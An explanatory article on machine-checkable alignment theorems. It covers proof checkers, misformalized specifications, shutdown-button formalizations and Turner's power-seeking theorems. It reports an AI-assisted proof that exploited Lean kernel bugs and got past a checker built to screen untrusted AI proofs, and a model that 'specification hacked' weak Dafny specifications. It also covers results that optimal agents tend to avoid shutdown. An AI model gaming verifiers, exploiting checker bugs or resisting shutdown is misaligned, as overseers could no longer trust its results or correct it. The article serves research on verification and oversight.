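# Machine-checkable alignment theorems and whether they apply to real AI systems

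## What a proof checker confirms and what it leaves open

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend. Much of the field is experimental, but researchers have also proved some theorems. For example, they have proved that under certain conditions, keeping options open is better for most goals, that agents of a certain kind interfere with their own shutdown button, and that an agent that acts only on proofs cannot fully trust a successor like itself. These theorems are machine-checkable, which means that someone can write the statement and the proof in a formal language and a computer program can verify every step. The program cannot determine whether the theorem applies to a real AI system, such as a large neural network.

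Every theorem is conditional, meaning that its conclusion follows if its assumptions hold. Pythagoras's theorem applies to flat triangles with a right angle, so a carpenter who relies on it for a table top still has to measure whether the corner is square. In alignment theorems, some assumptions are meant to describe AI systems, such as "the agent maximizes expected reward". These are modelling assumptions, and the proof takes them as given.

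### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. Lean is a widely used example. Lean users rarely write out every step. They type short commands, called tactics, and Lean runs search procedures that assemble the full derivation. A small separate program, the kernel, then checks that derivation. The search procedures can be long, complicated and full of bugs, but nobody needs to trust them because the kernel checks whatever they produce, according to *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof checker, has fewer than 500 lines of code, few enough for a person to check by hand, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*.

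When a trusted kernel checks a proof, the proof's length doesn't affect its reliability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of alignment, wrote in a 2005 mailing-list comment that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the logical system is consistent. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints the comment. Length does affect the reliability of proofs on paper. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists errors in published proofs about learning algorithms, including one in a peer-reviewed 2012 paper whose own erratum indicates that one of its major results is entirely wrong.

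### Three questions about a theorem

*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) splits the problem of believing a formal proof into two questions: "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can answer only the first, because the second requires comparing a formal sentence with an informal idea, and only a person has access to the idea. To make that comparison, the reader can skip the proof and read only the formal statement, the definitions behind it and any outstanding assumptions.

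Pollack also raised a further problem. Even after engineers verify a piece of hardware, he noted, its behaviour remains uncertain, because the specification refers to a model of the physical world and no model is complete. Anyone who wants to use a theorem about AI therefore faces three questions:

- **Meaning:** does the formal statement say what its author meant?
- **Derivation:** does the proof establish the formal statement?
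- **Fit:** do the assumptions hold of the real system?

A proof checker can confirm only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. The formal statement may still fail to express the intended claim. This error is called misformalization, and it is a known hazard when AI systems write Lean. Someone also has to judge whether the assumptions match the real system closely enough for the conclusion to apply to it.

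MIRI has collected cases from cryptography in which the formal requirement, the proof or the model of the computer was wrong. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only by factoring a very large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that breaking it would be much easier for an attacker who tricked the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's formal requirement had left out that attack, so meeting it did not make the system secure in the ordinary sense. A digital signature scheme published in 2007 had an error in its four-page security proof, and other cryptographers broke the scheme two years later. A proof checker would have caught that error. Attackers have also read secrets from the power consumption of the computer that runs the encryption, which security proofs usually leave out of their model.

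### A toy theorem about a reward-maximizing agent

Most theorems in this field describe an agent in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities for each next state after each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected total reward.

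A robot starts in a hall and can turn left into a cupboard or right into a kitchen. It then stays in whichever room it enters.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | left | 1 | Cupboard |
| Hall | right | 0 | Kitchen |
| Cupboard | stay | 0 | Cupboard |
| Kitchen | stay | 1 | Kitchen |

The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value, one two steps later for 0.81, and so on. Turning left gives a total of 1. Turning right gives nothing at first and then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 9. The toy theorem is that every agent that maximizes this reward turns right in the hall.

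A policy that turns left with probability p collects on average p × 1 + (1 − p) × 9, or 9 − 8p. This is largest only when p is 0, so an optimal policy never turns left. A proof checker's kernel could easily verify this short proof.

A formal statement can fail to mean what its writer intended, and the mistake is more likely to go unnoticed if it makes the statement easier to prove. Suppose the person who writes the Lean version mistakenly types 0.4 for the discount factor. Turning right is then worth only about 0.67, so the theorem is false and the mistake shows up when no proof goes through. But suppose the person defines an optimal policy as one whose expected total exceeds that of every policy, instead of every other policy. No policy's expected total exceeds itself, so no policy meets the definition. "Every optimal policy turns right" is then vacuously true, because there are no optimal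 policies for it to be false of. The kernel accepts the proof, and would also accept a proof that every optimal policy turns left.

### Whether a trained network meets the assumption

A developer might train a neural network on the same reward function in place of the ideal agent. A network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. This one takes in a description of the state and outputs a probability for each action. As the network acts, a program records the rewards, and an optimization procedure shifts each parameter slightly to make well-rewarded actions more probable. After many rounds, the developer stops training and keeps the parameters as they are. The reward has shaped those parameters, but the procedure never checks whether some other policy would collect more reward.

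Another may well do so. Suppose each practice run lasts only two steps, to save computing time. Turning left then earns 1 and turning right earns 0.9, so training pushes the network to the left. The theorem is still true and the reward function is still the one in the table, but the network isn't the kind of agent the theorem describes.

The mismatch can also be slight. A network that turns right 97 per cent of the time collects 8.76 on average instead of 9, so it is not optimal and the theorem does not cover it. A weaker theorem does cover it. Any policy that collects at least 9 − ε on average turns left with probability at most ε/8. This version is more useful because an engineer can estimate the average reward by running the network. The engineer still has to know that 9 is the best possible total and test the network under the conditions that matter. With only three states, one could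 simply watch the robot, but people want theorems for situations they cannot safely watch, where it is hardest to establish that a theorem applies.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, is a larger example. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof treats proving as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state is the list of goals still open in Lean, an action is a tactic, and Lean carries out the transition. Each step slightly reduces the reward, so shorter proofs score higher. The transitions in this model match the real ones exactly because Lean produces them. The assumption of an optimal policy fails, however, because such a policy would find the shortest proof of every provable statement it was given, and no trained network comes near that.

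Could another theorem close the gap by showing that training leads to an optimal policy? For one simple method it can. Zhang gave a Lean proof about Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one number, q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the total reward that follows if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as possible. After each step the method adjusts one entry:

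new q(s, a) = old q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best q in the next state − old q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and α is a small step size. Zhang proved that, with probability 1, the table converges to the correct values, which determine an optimal policy. This result is substantial and its proof is machine-checked, but it concerns a lookup table in the limit of infinitely many updates, and a large neural network has no such table. Even small examples can fall outside results of this type. A second theorem in the same work, on a method for estimating how much reward a fixed policy collects, assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which the robot in the kitchen cannot do.

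### Accepting a proof without trusting its author

A formal proof can be checked without considering its author's motives, which makes proofs attractive to people who want help from an AI they do not trust. If such an AI argues in English that its design is safe, the reader has to consider whether the argument contains a deliberate flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people can validate proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the AI that wrote them, since no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a falsehood. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which software comes with a proof that it meets a specification. They want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI assistance, and they expect that the resulting software will generally not be a neural network, because networks look too messy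 to verify.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends its strictest procedure for cases such as "unaligned AI". In that procedure, a person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool named comparator then builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, replays it through Lean's kernel or an independent checker, and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one.

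In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The file exploited a bug that, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), worked even against comparator. Lean's chief architect recounts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the disproof also got past a slightly outdated version of nanoda, the main independent checker, through a second, unrelated bug. In September the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more ways to prove "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

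These were programming errors, and the September ones required deliberately constructed input, so they pose little risk to a mathematician checking her own work. The risk is greater for someone checking the work of a distrusted AI, especially since AI systems have become good at finding such errors. Using additional checkers helps if they are independent. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker for Lean written in Lean, along with proofs that parts of it are correct, and that work exposed another soundness bug. But Lean4Lean shared the July bug, because its code for that part was copied from the official kernel.

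### The AI that may only output proofs

The idea of relying on proofs alone is older than these tools. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a page Yudkowsky wrote with others for the explanatory site Arbital, presents it in a dialogue. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that it could manipulate whoever reads the answers, so Alice adds restrictions, including a sealed chamber on the Moon, layers of simulation and answers of only a few bits. Bob finds a way around each one. Alice finally proposes that the AI output only proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A verifier reads each proof, outputs a single 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might be safe but says that the AI is now useless.

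Bob objects that nobody knows which theorem to ask for. He says alignment researchers at MIRI almost never had an exact statement that needed only a proof, and spent most of their effort coming up with the statements. In his view, an oracle that proved the theorems it was given would have advanced some branches of mathematics by decades, but alignment research by perhaps a month. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well. Bob answers that this would give up the protection, because an AI that chooses what to prove about the design of future AIs has many ways to influence those AIs.

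Bob's estimate describes one institute's style of work, and a group with a more precise specification could benefit more from the oracle. Tegmark and Omohundro name some candidates, such as a proof that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. Specifications about the wider world are harder to write. In the discussion thread *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, a commenter accepts Omohundro's point that code can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but asks how anyone would specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet.

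Later proposals try to give the request a standard form. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a document for the British research funder ARIA, argues for combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three parts: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a guarantee that the AI meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it does not. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so whether it applies to a real system depends on how well the model fits that system and its surroundings. The paper calls for a model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research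 Priorities* (2025) lists such models as a research goal and notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

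## Turning alignment claims into formal statements

Before anyone can prove that an AI system is safe, someone has to define "safe" in a formal language. If that definition doesn't match the intended meaning, a correct proof can still prove the wrong claim.

### Three faulty theorems about a shutdown button

Take the claim that an agent does not resist shutdown. Its operators have a button and want the agent to stop when they press it. In simplified Lean, one could write:

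```
∀ s, pressed s → agent s = shutDown
```

Here ∀ means "for every" and → means "implies". The line means that in every state s where someone has pressed the button, the agent chooses the action `shutDown`. This leaves out part of the idea, because an agent can satisfy it by locking the operators out of the control room so that nobody ever reaches the button.

Suppose the author wants to show that suitable rewards make the agent obey:

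```
theorem obeys_button (agent : State → Action)
    (work_pays   : ∀ s, reward s work > reward s shutDown)
    (button_pays : ∀ s, pressed s → reward s shutDown > reward s work)
    (can_press   : ∃ s, pressed s) :
    ∀ s, pressed s → agent s = shutDown
```

The lines in brackets are assumptions and the last line is the conclusion. The assumptions are that working has a higher payoff than shutting down, that shutting down has a higher payoff after a press, and that there is (∃) some state in which someone has pressed the button. The first two contradict each other in any state after a press, and the third guarantees that such a state exists, so nothing satisfies all three, even though each looks sensible on its own. The theorem is therefore vacuous, and Lean would also accept a proof of the opposite conclusion. One clue is that the theorem covers every agent, though no assumption mentions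 how the agent chooses its actions. The mistake is that `work_pays` should have been limited to states before the press. A good test for this kind of error is to construct one concrete example, with actual states and numbers, that meets every assumption.

Another author wants to show that a single design succeeds in every world. Let `obeys agent world` mean that in this world the agent works until someone presses the button and then stops.

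```
wanted:   ∃ agent, ∀ world, obeys agent world
written:  ∀ world, ∃ agent, obeys agent world
```

The intended statement requires one agent that obeys in all worlds, but the written statement requires only that each world has some agent that obeys in it, possibly a different one each time. Suppose the agent sees only a light. In one world, red means someone has pressed the button and green means nobody has. In another world, the colours have the opposite meanings. The written statement is easy to prove by choosing an agent that stops at red for the first world and one that stops at green for the second. The intended statement is false, because a single agent would have to stop at red in the first world and carry on at red in the second, with no way to tell which world it is in. Proving the written statement therefore doesn't help a developer who must release one agent without knowing which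 world it will face.

A definition can also contain the conclusion:

```
structure SafeAgent where
  act   : State → Action
  obeys : ∀ s, pressed s → act s = shutDown

theorem safe_agents_obey (A : SafeAgent) :
    ∀ s, pressed s → A.act s = shutDown := A.obeys
```

A structure in Lean bundles data and conditions. A policy counts as a `SafeAgent` only if it comes with a proof that it shuts down, and the theorem repeats that proof. The theorem is correct, and it isn't vacuous, because an agent that always shuts down qualifies. But it doesn't show whether any particular agent is a `SafeAgent`, which was the original question. Programmers legitimately use such definitions to require a proof from whoever builds the agent. The definitions are misleading only if a reader takes the theorem for a discovery about agents.

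### The Lean proof of the utility theorem

A published example involves John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem about choice under uncertainty. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The theorem applies to anyone who can rank all lotteries consistently and whose ranking meets two further conditions, continuity and independence. Independence means that someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefers p mixed with a third lottery to q mixed with that lottery in the same proportion. For any such person, there is a utility function that gives each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

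Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a Lean proof of this theorem and describes it as "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment". The paper adds code that defines aligned preferences, reward learning and safe exploration. The code and the text around it do not match:

| Name in the code | Li's description | What the code contains |
|---|---|---|
| `safetyConstraint` | Sets provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes | A condition that every AI's preferences meet |
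| `deferencePrinciple` | Shows how to derive the AI's preferences from human ones | A condition that, on the natural reading, reverses human preferences |
| `safety_guarantee` | A theorem that safe policies avoid unsafe actions | Part of the definition of a safe policy |
| `reward_learning_vnm_compliant` | A proof that learned reward models are rational | An axiom, which Lean accepts without proof |

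In slightly simplified form, the safety constraint is:

```
∀ p x, isCatastrophic x → p x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
```

For every lottery p with some chance of a catastrophe, there must be a lottery q that the AI ranks at least as high as p. Choosing q = p always works, because every lottery ranks at least as high as itself. Every AI therefore meets this condition, even one whose favourite outcome is the catastrophe. If the AI had to strictly prefer q to p, the catastrophe could not be its favourite outcome, but it could still be its second favourite.

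The deference principle is:

```
∀ p q, (∀ r, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q
```

Suppose people prefer tea to poison, and `humanPrefs`, like `pref`, lists the better option first. Let p be poison and q be tea. If poison is at least as good as some option, then tea is too, so the condition in brackets holds and the AI must rank poison at least as high as tea. If human preferences meet the axioms of the utility theorem, the only AIs that qualify are those that reverse every human preference and those that are indifferent to everything. The line would be correct if `humanPrefs` listed the worse option first, but the code does not specify an order.

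The axiom about reward learning has a deeper fault because it leads to a contradiction. Under the axiom, any reward model that fits a non-empty set of human comparisons with no direct contradictions has complete and transitive preferences. The code gives a formula for those preferences, but in Lean a formula in that position is only a default, which a user can replace. A user can therefore supply a model that ranks A above B and makes no other comparison. If the only human comparison also ranks A above B, the model meets every condition, and the axiom implies that its preferences are complete although they are not. Every other statement follows from this contradiction.

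None of this affects the proof of the utility theorem, which does not use the alignment code. Lean would not reject that code, because a definition cannot be false and Lean accepts whatever its user declares as an axiom.

### When an AI proves an easier statement

Mathematicians have met the same problem in AI-written proofs of questions that Paul Erdős posed. A website catalogues these questions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind project that has translated many of them, along with other problems, into 7,559 Lean statements.

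On 30 November 2025 news spread that Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, had solved Erdős problem 124. The problem asks when every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain given numbers. Within an hour of the first message in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked someone to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". The proof was valid, but it did not solve the problem Erdős had intended. Terence Tao explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis in two of the three papers where he posed the problem. Without it, the answer follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether every whole number is a sum of distinct terms of a sequence. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's comment that Aristotle had solved "this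 weaker version of the problem within hours". According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, though Aristotle's proof did not use it.

*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations into three kinds: errors in translation, informal text that lacks detail, and informal text that doesn't say what its author intended. Problem 480 was mistranslated, and the mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting the error. Problem 728 was worded too vaguely. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), which recounts how AI systems solved it that January, notes that Erdős's intended reading was unclear. The omission in problem 124 is an error in the source text.

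### How often translations fail

Good figures on error rates are scarce because someone has to judge each statement. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed. That is about 4 per cent of the current number of statements, and the true rate is probably higher because the count includes only errors that somebody noticed. At least 83 per cent of the fixed errors arose in translating a correct informal text. The count doesn't measure AI systems alone, because people wrote the early statements by hand, while most recent contributors use AI tools.

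Other figures mix translation errors with different faults. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for translating research papers into Lean, reports that Google DeepMind graded 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5 per cent "meaningfully correct". The paper argues that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. Such a proof rules out faulty arguments but not a faulty formal statement, as Aristotle's trivial proof of problem 480 shows.

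In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a formal specification. Training rewarded the model for passing the verifier, and its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent of the maximum. Tan then read the model's output on five of those tasks. The specification for a task about packing cowbells required only that the answer be at least 0, so the model wrote a program that always returned 0. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called that function. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier worked correctly in accepting them. Tan calls this behaviour specification hacking.

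To remove such tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score 2,334 Dafny tasks on whether the specification matched the intended task, whether it gave away the solution, and how hard the task was. Only 1,149 tasks passed. When Tan repeated the training on this stricter set, the held-out reward peaked at 24.7 per cent and ended at 9.7. The filter doesn't show how many tasks failed only because the specification didn't match the intended task, and an AI rather than a person did the scoring. But the experiment does show that a system rewarded for verified results learns to exploit weak specifications, because they are easier to satisfy, even without any intent to deceive.

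### The volume of AI-written proofs

AI systems now produce formal mathematics far faster than people can read it. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model wrote a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and checked it in Lean. That month, Anthropic's Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13.4 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate lemmas. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that OpenAI warned the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

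A reader has to check only the final statement and the definitions behind it, however long the proof is. It helps if other people wrote these before the proof existed. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Navier–Stokes proof used a statement already in the Google DeepMind collection, with changes only to technical details such as notation and imports. Yan and colleagues followed a similar order in their work on data compression, comparing the definitions and theorem statements with the intended mathematics before they let an AI complete the proofs.

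Reviewers can also test a definition. The Google DeepMind collection includes 2,144 small test statements for checking that definitions give the expected answer in simple cases. AlphaProof also regularly tries to prove and disprove the collection's open problems, and when it succeeds, it is usually because the problem was misformalized. The same test would expose the contradictory theorem about the shutdown button, since a prover could quickly derive both the conclusion and its opposite.

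### Selecting what a person must read

In a large project, it isn't obvious which definitions affect the main theorem. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that finds them. In the paper's example, an AI translates "3/2 = 1.5" into Lean without specifying the kind of number. Lean defaults to whole numbers, for which division discards the remainder, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1, and Lean accepts a proof of it.

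The tool leaves out whatever matters only to a theorem's proof, which the kernel has already checked. It looks inside definitions, however, because their contents affect the meaning of everything that uses them. The selection works as follows:

1. The tool lists every theorem and definition in the project and draws an arrow from each to the items it uses.
2. The reader chooses one or more main theorems.
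3. The tool deletes every arrow that comes from the proof of a theorem. It keeps the arrows that come from statements and from the insides of definitions.
4. It follows the remaining arrows from the main theorems and marks everything it reaches.
5. It adds every axiom in the project, including those that it did not reach.

This reduced 227 items to 14 for the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, a model of random movement. The average reduction was between 94 and 99 per cent in three projects that consist mostly of proofs, but only 27 per cent in a cryptography project that consists mostly of definitions. Alignment theorems may well resemble the cryptography project, because much of their content lies in definitions of agents, environments and goals. Step 5 would put the faulty axiom about reward learning on the reader's list.

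The selection relies on Lean's standard library and Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, to define their terms correctly. Yanahama and Sannai measured how many items remain to be read, but not how long people take to read them or whether they notice errors.

### Comparing the formal statement with the text

Once a reader knows which statements matter, someone has to compare them with the original. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a workflow for researchers in economics and computing who do not know Lean. An AI translates a whole paper into Lean and puts the definitions and theorem statements, without the proofs, in one short file. A second AI, which has not seen the paper, translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics. A third checks whether this version is equivalent to the original. If it is uncertain, it can flag the statement for a person.

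A web page then shows the original statement, the Lean code, the back-translation and the AI's verdict side by side. A reviewer can record whether the translation is right, and the system stores that decision with the reviewer's name and a digital fingerprint of the Lean statement. If someone later changes the Lean statement, the fingerprint no longer matches.

By July 2026 the project had fully translated 20 papers and contained 986,391 lines of code. Garg reports that translation errors were the most common problem. In one type, the Lean version assumed something it should have proved. People have rarely used the web page, however, so most statements have been checked only by AI systems of the same kind as the translator, which may make the same mistakes. Many of the intended users could not check the statements themselves. Garg gives the Lean definition of a standard method for choosing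 between uncertain options and admits being unable to tell whether it is correct.

Authors can also publish the differences they know of between a paper and its formal version. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) compares two ways of compressing a sequence of letters. AI systems found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean version. A guide to the code gives the Lean counterpart of each numbered definition, statement and proof step, and lists differences in form, such as explicit constants in Lean where the paper uses notation that hides constant factors. The paper also states which results from earlier work the Lean proofs take as hypotheses. Mayer personally checked the Lean versions of the three main results, and the definitions they use, against the text.

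A Lean project on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, includes a similar disclosure. The project disproves a conjecture of Erdős about the number of pairs of points at distance 1. Its description states that the theorem is weaker than the version in a public benchmark and lists the axioms the proof uses. Such disclosures show readers where to look, but they can include only differences the author noticed.

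### Why alignment terms are harder to check

All these methods compare a formal statement with something more reliable. In mathematics that is often a textbook definition. Yan and colleagues, for instance, had to define when a compression scheme can reach a given quality. A standard textbook uses a limit, which does not always exist, and they chose a related quantity that does. Any specialist can see where the two definitions differ. A wrong formal definition also tends to make familiar theorems fail, which exposes the error.

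Resisting shutdown has no textbook definition. An agent that cuts the wire to its off button clearly resists. It is less clear whether an agent resists if it finishes saving a file before it stops, truthfully tells its operators that a shutdown would be expensive, or starts a copy of itself on another computer and then shuts down promptly. A definition that covers only tampering with the button would miss the copy, while one that covers every action that makes operators less likely to press it would count good work as resistance, because operators rarely switch off a system that is doing well.

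In such cases, a back-translation could reveal that the Lean code covers only the wire, but someone would still have to decide whether the informal claim was meant to cover the copy. In the terms of *Formal Conjectures*, the fault would lie in the source or its lack of detail, and no author could fix it by recalling a hypothesis he forgot to write down. Alignment also has few established theorems for testing a new definition, and Alex Turner had to correct an early theorem of his own about agents that seek power.

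## The power-seeking theorems

The theorem that Alex Turner had to correct was an early attempt to prove the instrumental convergence thesis. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others had argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with most goals. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun replied that this wrongly attributes a human desire for power to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tried to clarify the dispute mathematically. It proved that in certain Markov decision processes, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The proofs assume only that an agent acts optimally, and nothing about its drives.

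### Power as average success

This example adds one room to the earlier robot example. From the hall, the robot can turn left into a cupboard, where it stays permanently, or right into a kitchen. It can stay in the kitchen or move to a pantry, where it also stays permanently. Rewards now depend on states instead of actions, so the robot receives a room's reward at every step it spends there.

Intuitively, the robot has more power in the kitchen than in the cupboard. Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent does on average across many reward functions:

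POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's current state.
- γ is the discount factor.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s now.
- V*(s, γ) is the highest expected total reward from s onwards, including R(s), with later rewards discounted.
- E is the average over reward functions, drawn from a probability distribution that the modeller chooses.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current step, which the agent can no longer affect. The later steps have weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights sum to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the reward per future step, and it stays on the same scale however patient the agent is.

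Suppose each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A robot in the cupboard can only collect the cupboard's reward, which averages 1/2, so the cupboard's POWER is 1/2. A robot in the kitchen can settle in the better of two rooms. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the kitchen's POWER is 2/3.

These figures depend on the distribution of reward functions. If every function in it gives reward only in the cupboard, the cupboard has the highest POWER. A general claim about the kitchen therefore has to hold across many distributions.

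### What "most" means

The theorems define "most" reward functions by counting. A reward function's orbit is the set of reward functions produced by permuting its values among the states in every possible way. One option beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is strictly better at least as often as it is strictly worse. The same definition works for distributions over reward functions, which can be permuted in the same way.

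Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a small example based on Pac-Man, the arcade game in which the player flees ghosts through a maze. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose only the final outcome matters, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

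| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six rows favour survival. In either of the other two, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival better. These swaps produce four different rows that favour survival, and the full argument works the same way.

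"Most" here means at least half, which is weaker than its ordinary meaning. When Turner and colleagues prove the stronger version of a result, it guarantees a strict majority in at least one orbit, but not necessarily in all of them.

### Two results about keeping options open

A policy's visit distribution lists how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state. The set of all visit distributions from a state represents the agent's options there. From the cupboard, the agent's only option is to stay. From the kitchen, it can either stay or spend one step there and the rest in the pantry.

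State s contains a copy of the options at state s′ if swapping the names of some states in pairs turns every option at s′ into an option at s. Swapping "cupboard" and "kitchen" turns "stay in the cupboard" into "stay in the kitchen". The kitchen therefore contains a copy of the cupboard's options, plus one more option.

The first result is that if s contains a copy of the options at s′, then s has more POWER than s′ for most reward functions, in the sense just defined. This holds at every discount factor. The copy may leave out any option that is not the single best one under any reward function.

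The proof works by pairing. Suppose that under some reward function R the robot can earn more from the cupboard than from the kitchen. Let R′ be the same function with the rewards of those two rooms exchanged. Then:

kitchen under R′ ≥ cupboard under R > kitchen under R ≥ cupboard under R′

The first step holds because whatever the robot can earn from the cupboard under R, it can earn from the kitchen under R′. The second step is the supposition. The third holds because exchanging the names again restores R, so whatever the robot can earn from the cupboard under R′, it can earn from the kitchen under R. The robot can therefore earn more from the kitchen than from the cupboard under R′.

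Every reward function that favours the cupboard thus has a partner in its orbit that favours the kitchen. The exchange never turns two different functions into the same one, so no two share a partner, and at least as many functions in each orbit favour the kitchen as favour the cupboard. Subtracting the current reward, as POWER requires, doesn't change this result, because the exchange moves that reward too.

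The second result compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. It requires that the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′. There are two conclusions, each with a further condition:

| Conclusion, for most reward functions | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Action a leads to more POWER than a′ | The agent cannot return to s after taking a′ |
| Action a is optimal more often than a′ | From s, the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions or an equivalent one |

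The robot in the hall meets both conditions, so turning right tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. The hall's reward doesn't affect the choice, so it can stay fixed, but the strength of the tendency depends on the rewards in the other three rooms. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for those rooms, turning right is optimal in four of the six arrangements. With rewards of 10, 9.5 and 0, it is optimal in only three. The difference comes from the arrangement with 9.5 in the cupboard, 0 in the kitchen and 10 in the pantry. There the robot can get 95 in the cupboard but only 90 by way of the kitchen, because the pantry's rewards start one step later. The theorem still holds, since three out of six counts as "most".

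### Why optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have the symmetry these results require. They prove another theorem for an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Such an agent can ignore the reward it collects along the way, because its average depends only on where it ends up, which may be a single state or a cycle that it repeats forever.

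If one set of these end points contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the remaining end points, then for most reward functions the agent prefers to end up in the first set. As a corollary, if there are at least two states where the agent could stay forever, then for any one of them, the agent tends to end up at one of the other end points instead.

Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Entering it rules out every other end point, so for most reward functions an optimal agent avoids it. In the full game of Pac-Man, immediate death leads to one end point, while survival leaves thousands open. The theorem therefore implies that an optimal agent avoids immediate death for most reward functions, even though most of the functions it covers look nothing like the game's real score.

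### Decision-makers that are not optimal

The 2022 paper drops the requirement of an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and produces outcomes with certain probabilities. The probability that the outcome is in the set X is written p(X | θ). Let A contain only death, and let B contain the cherry and the apple.

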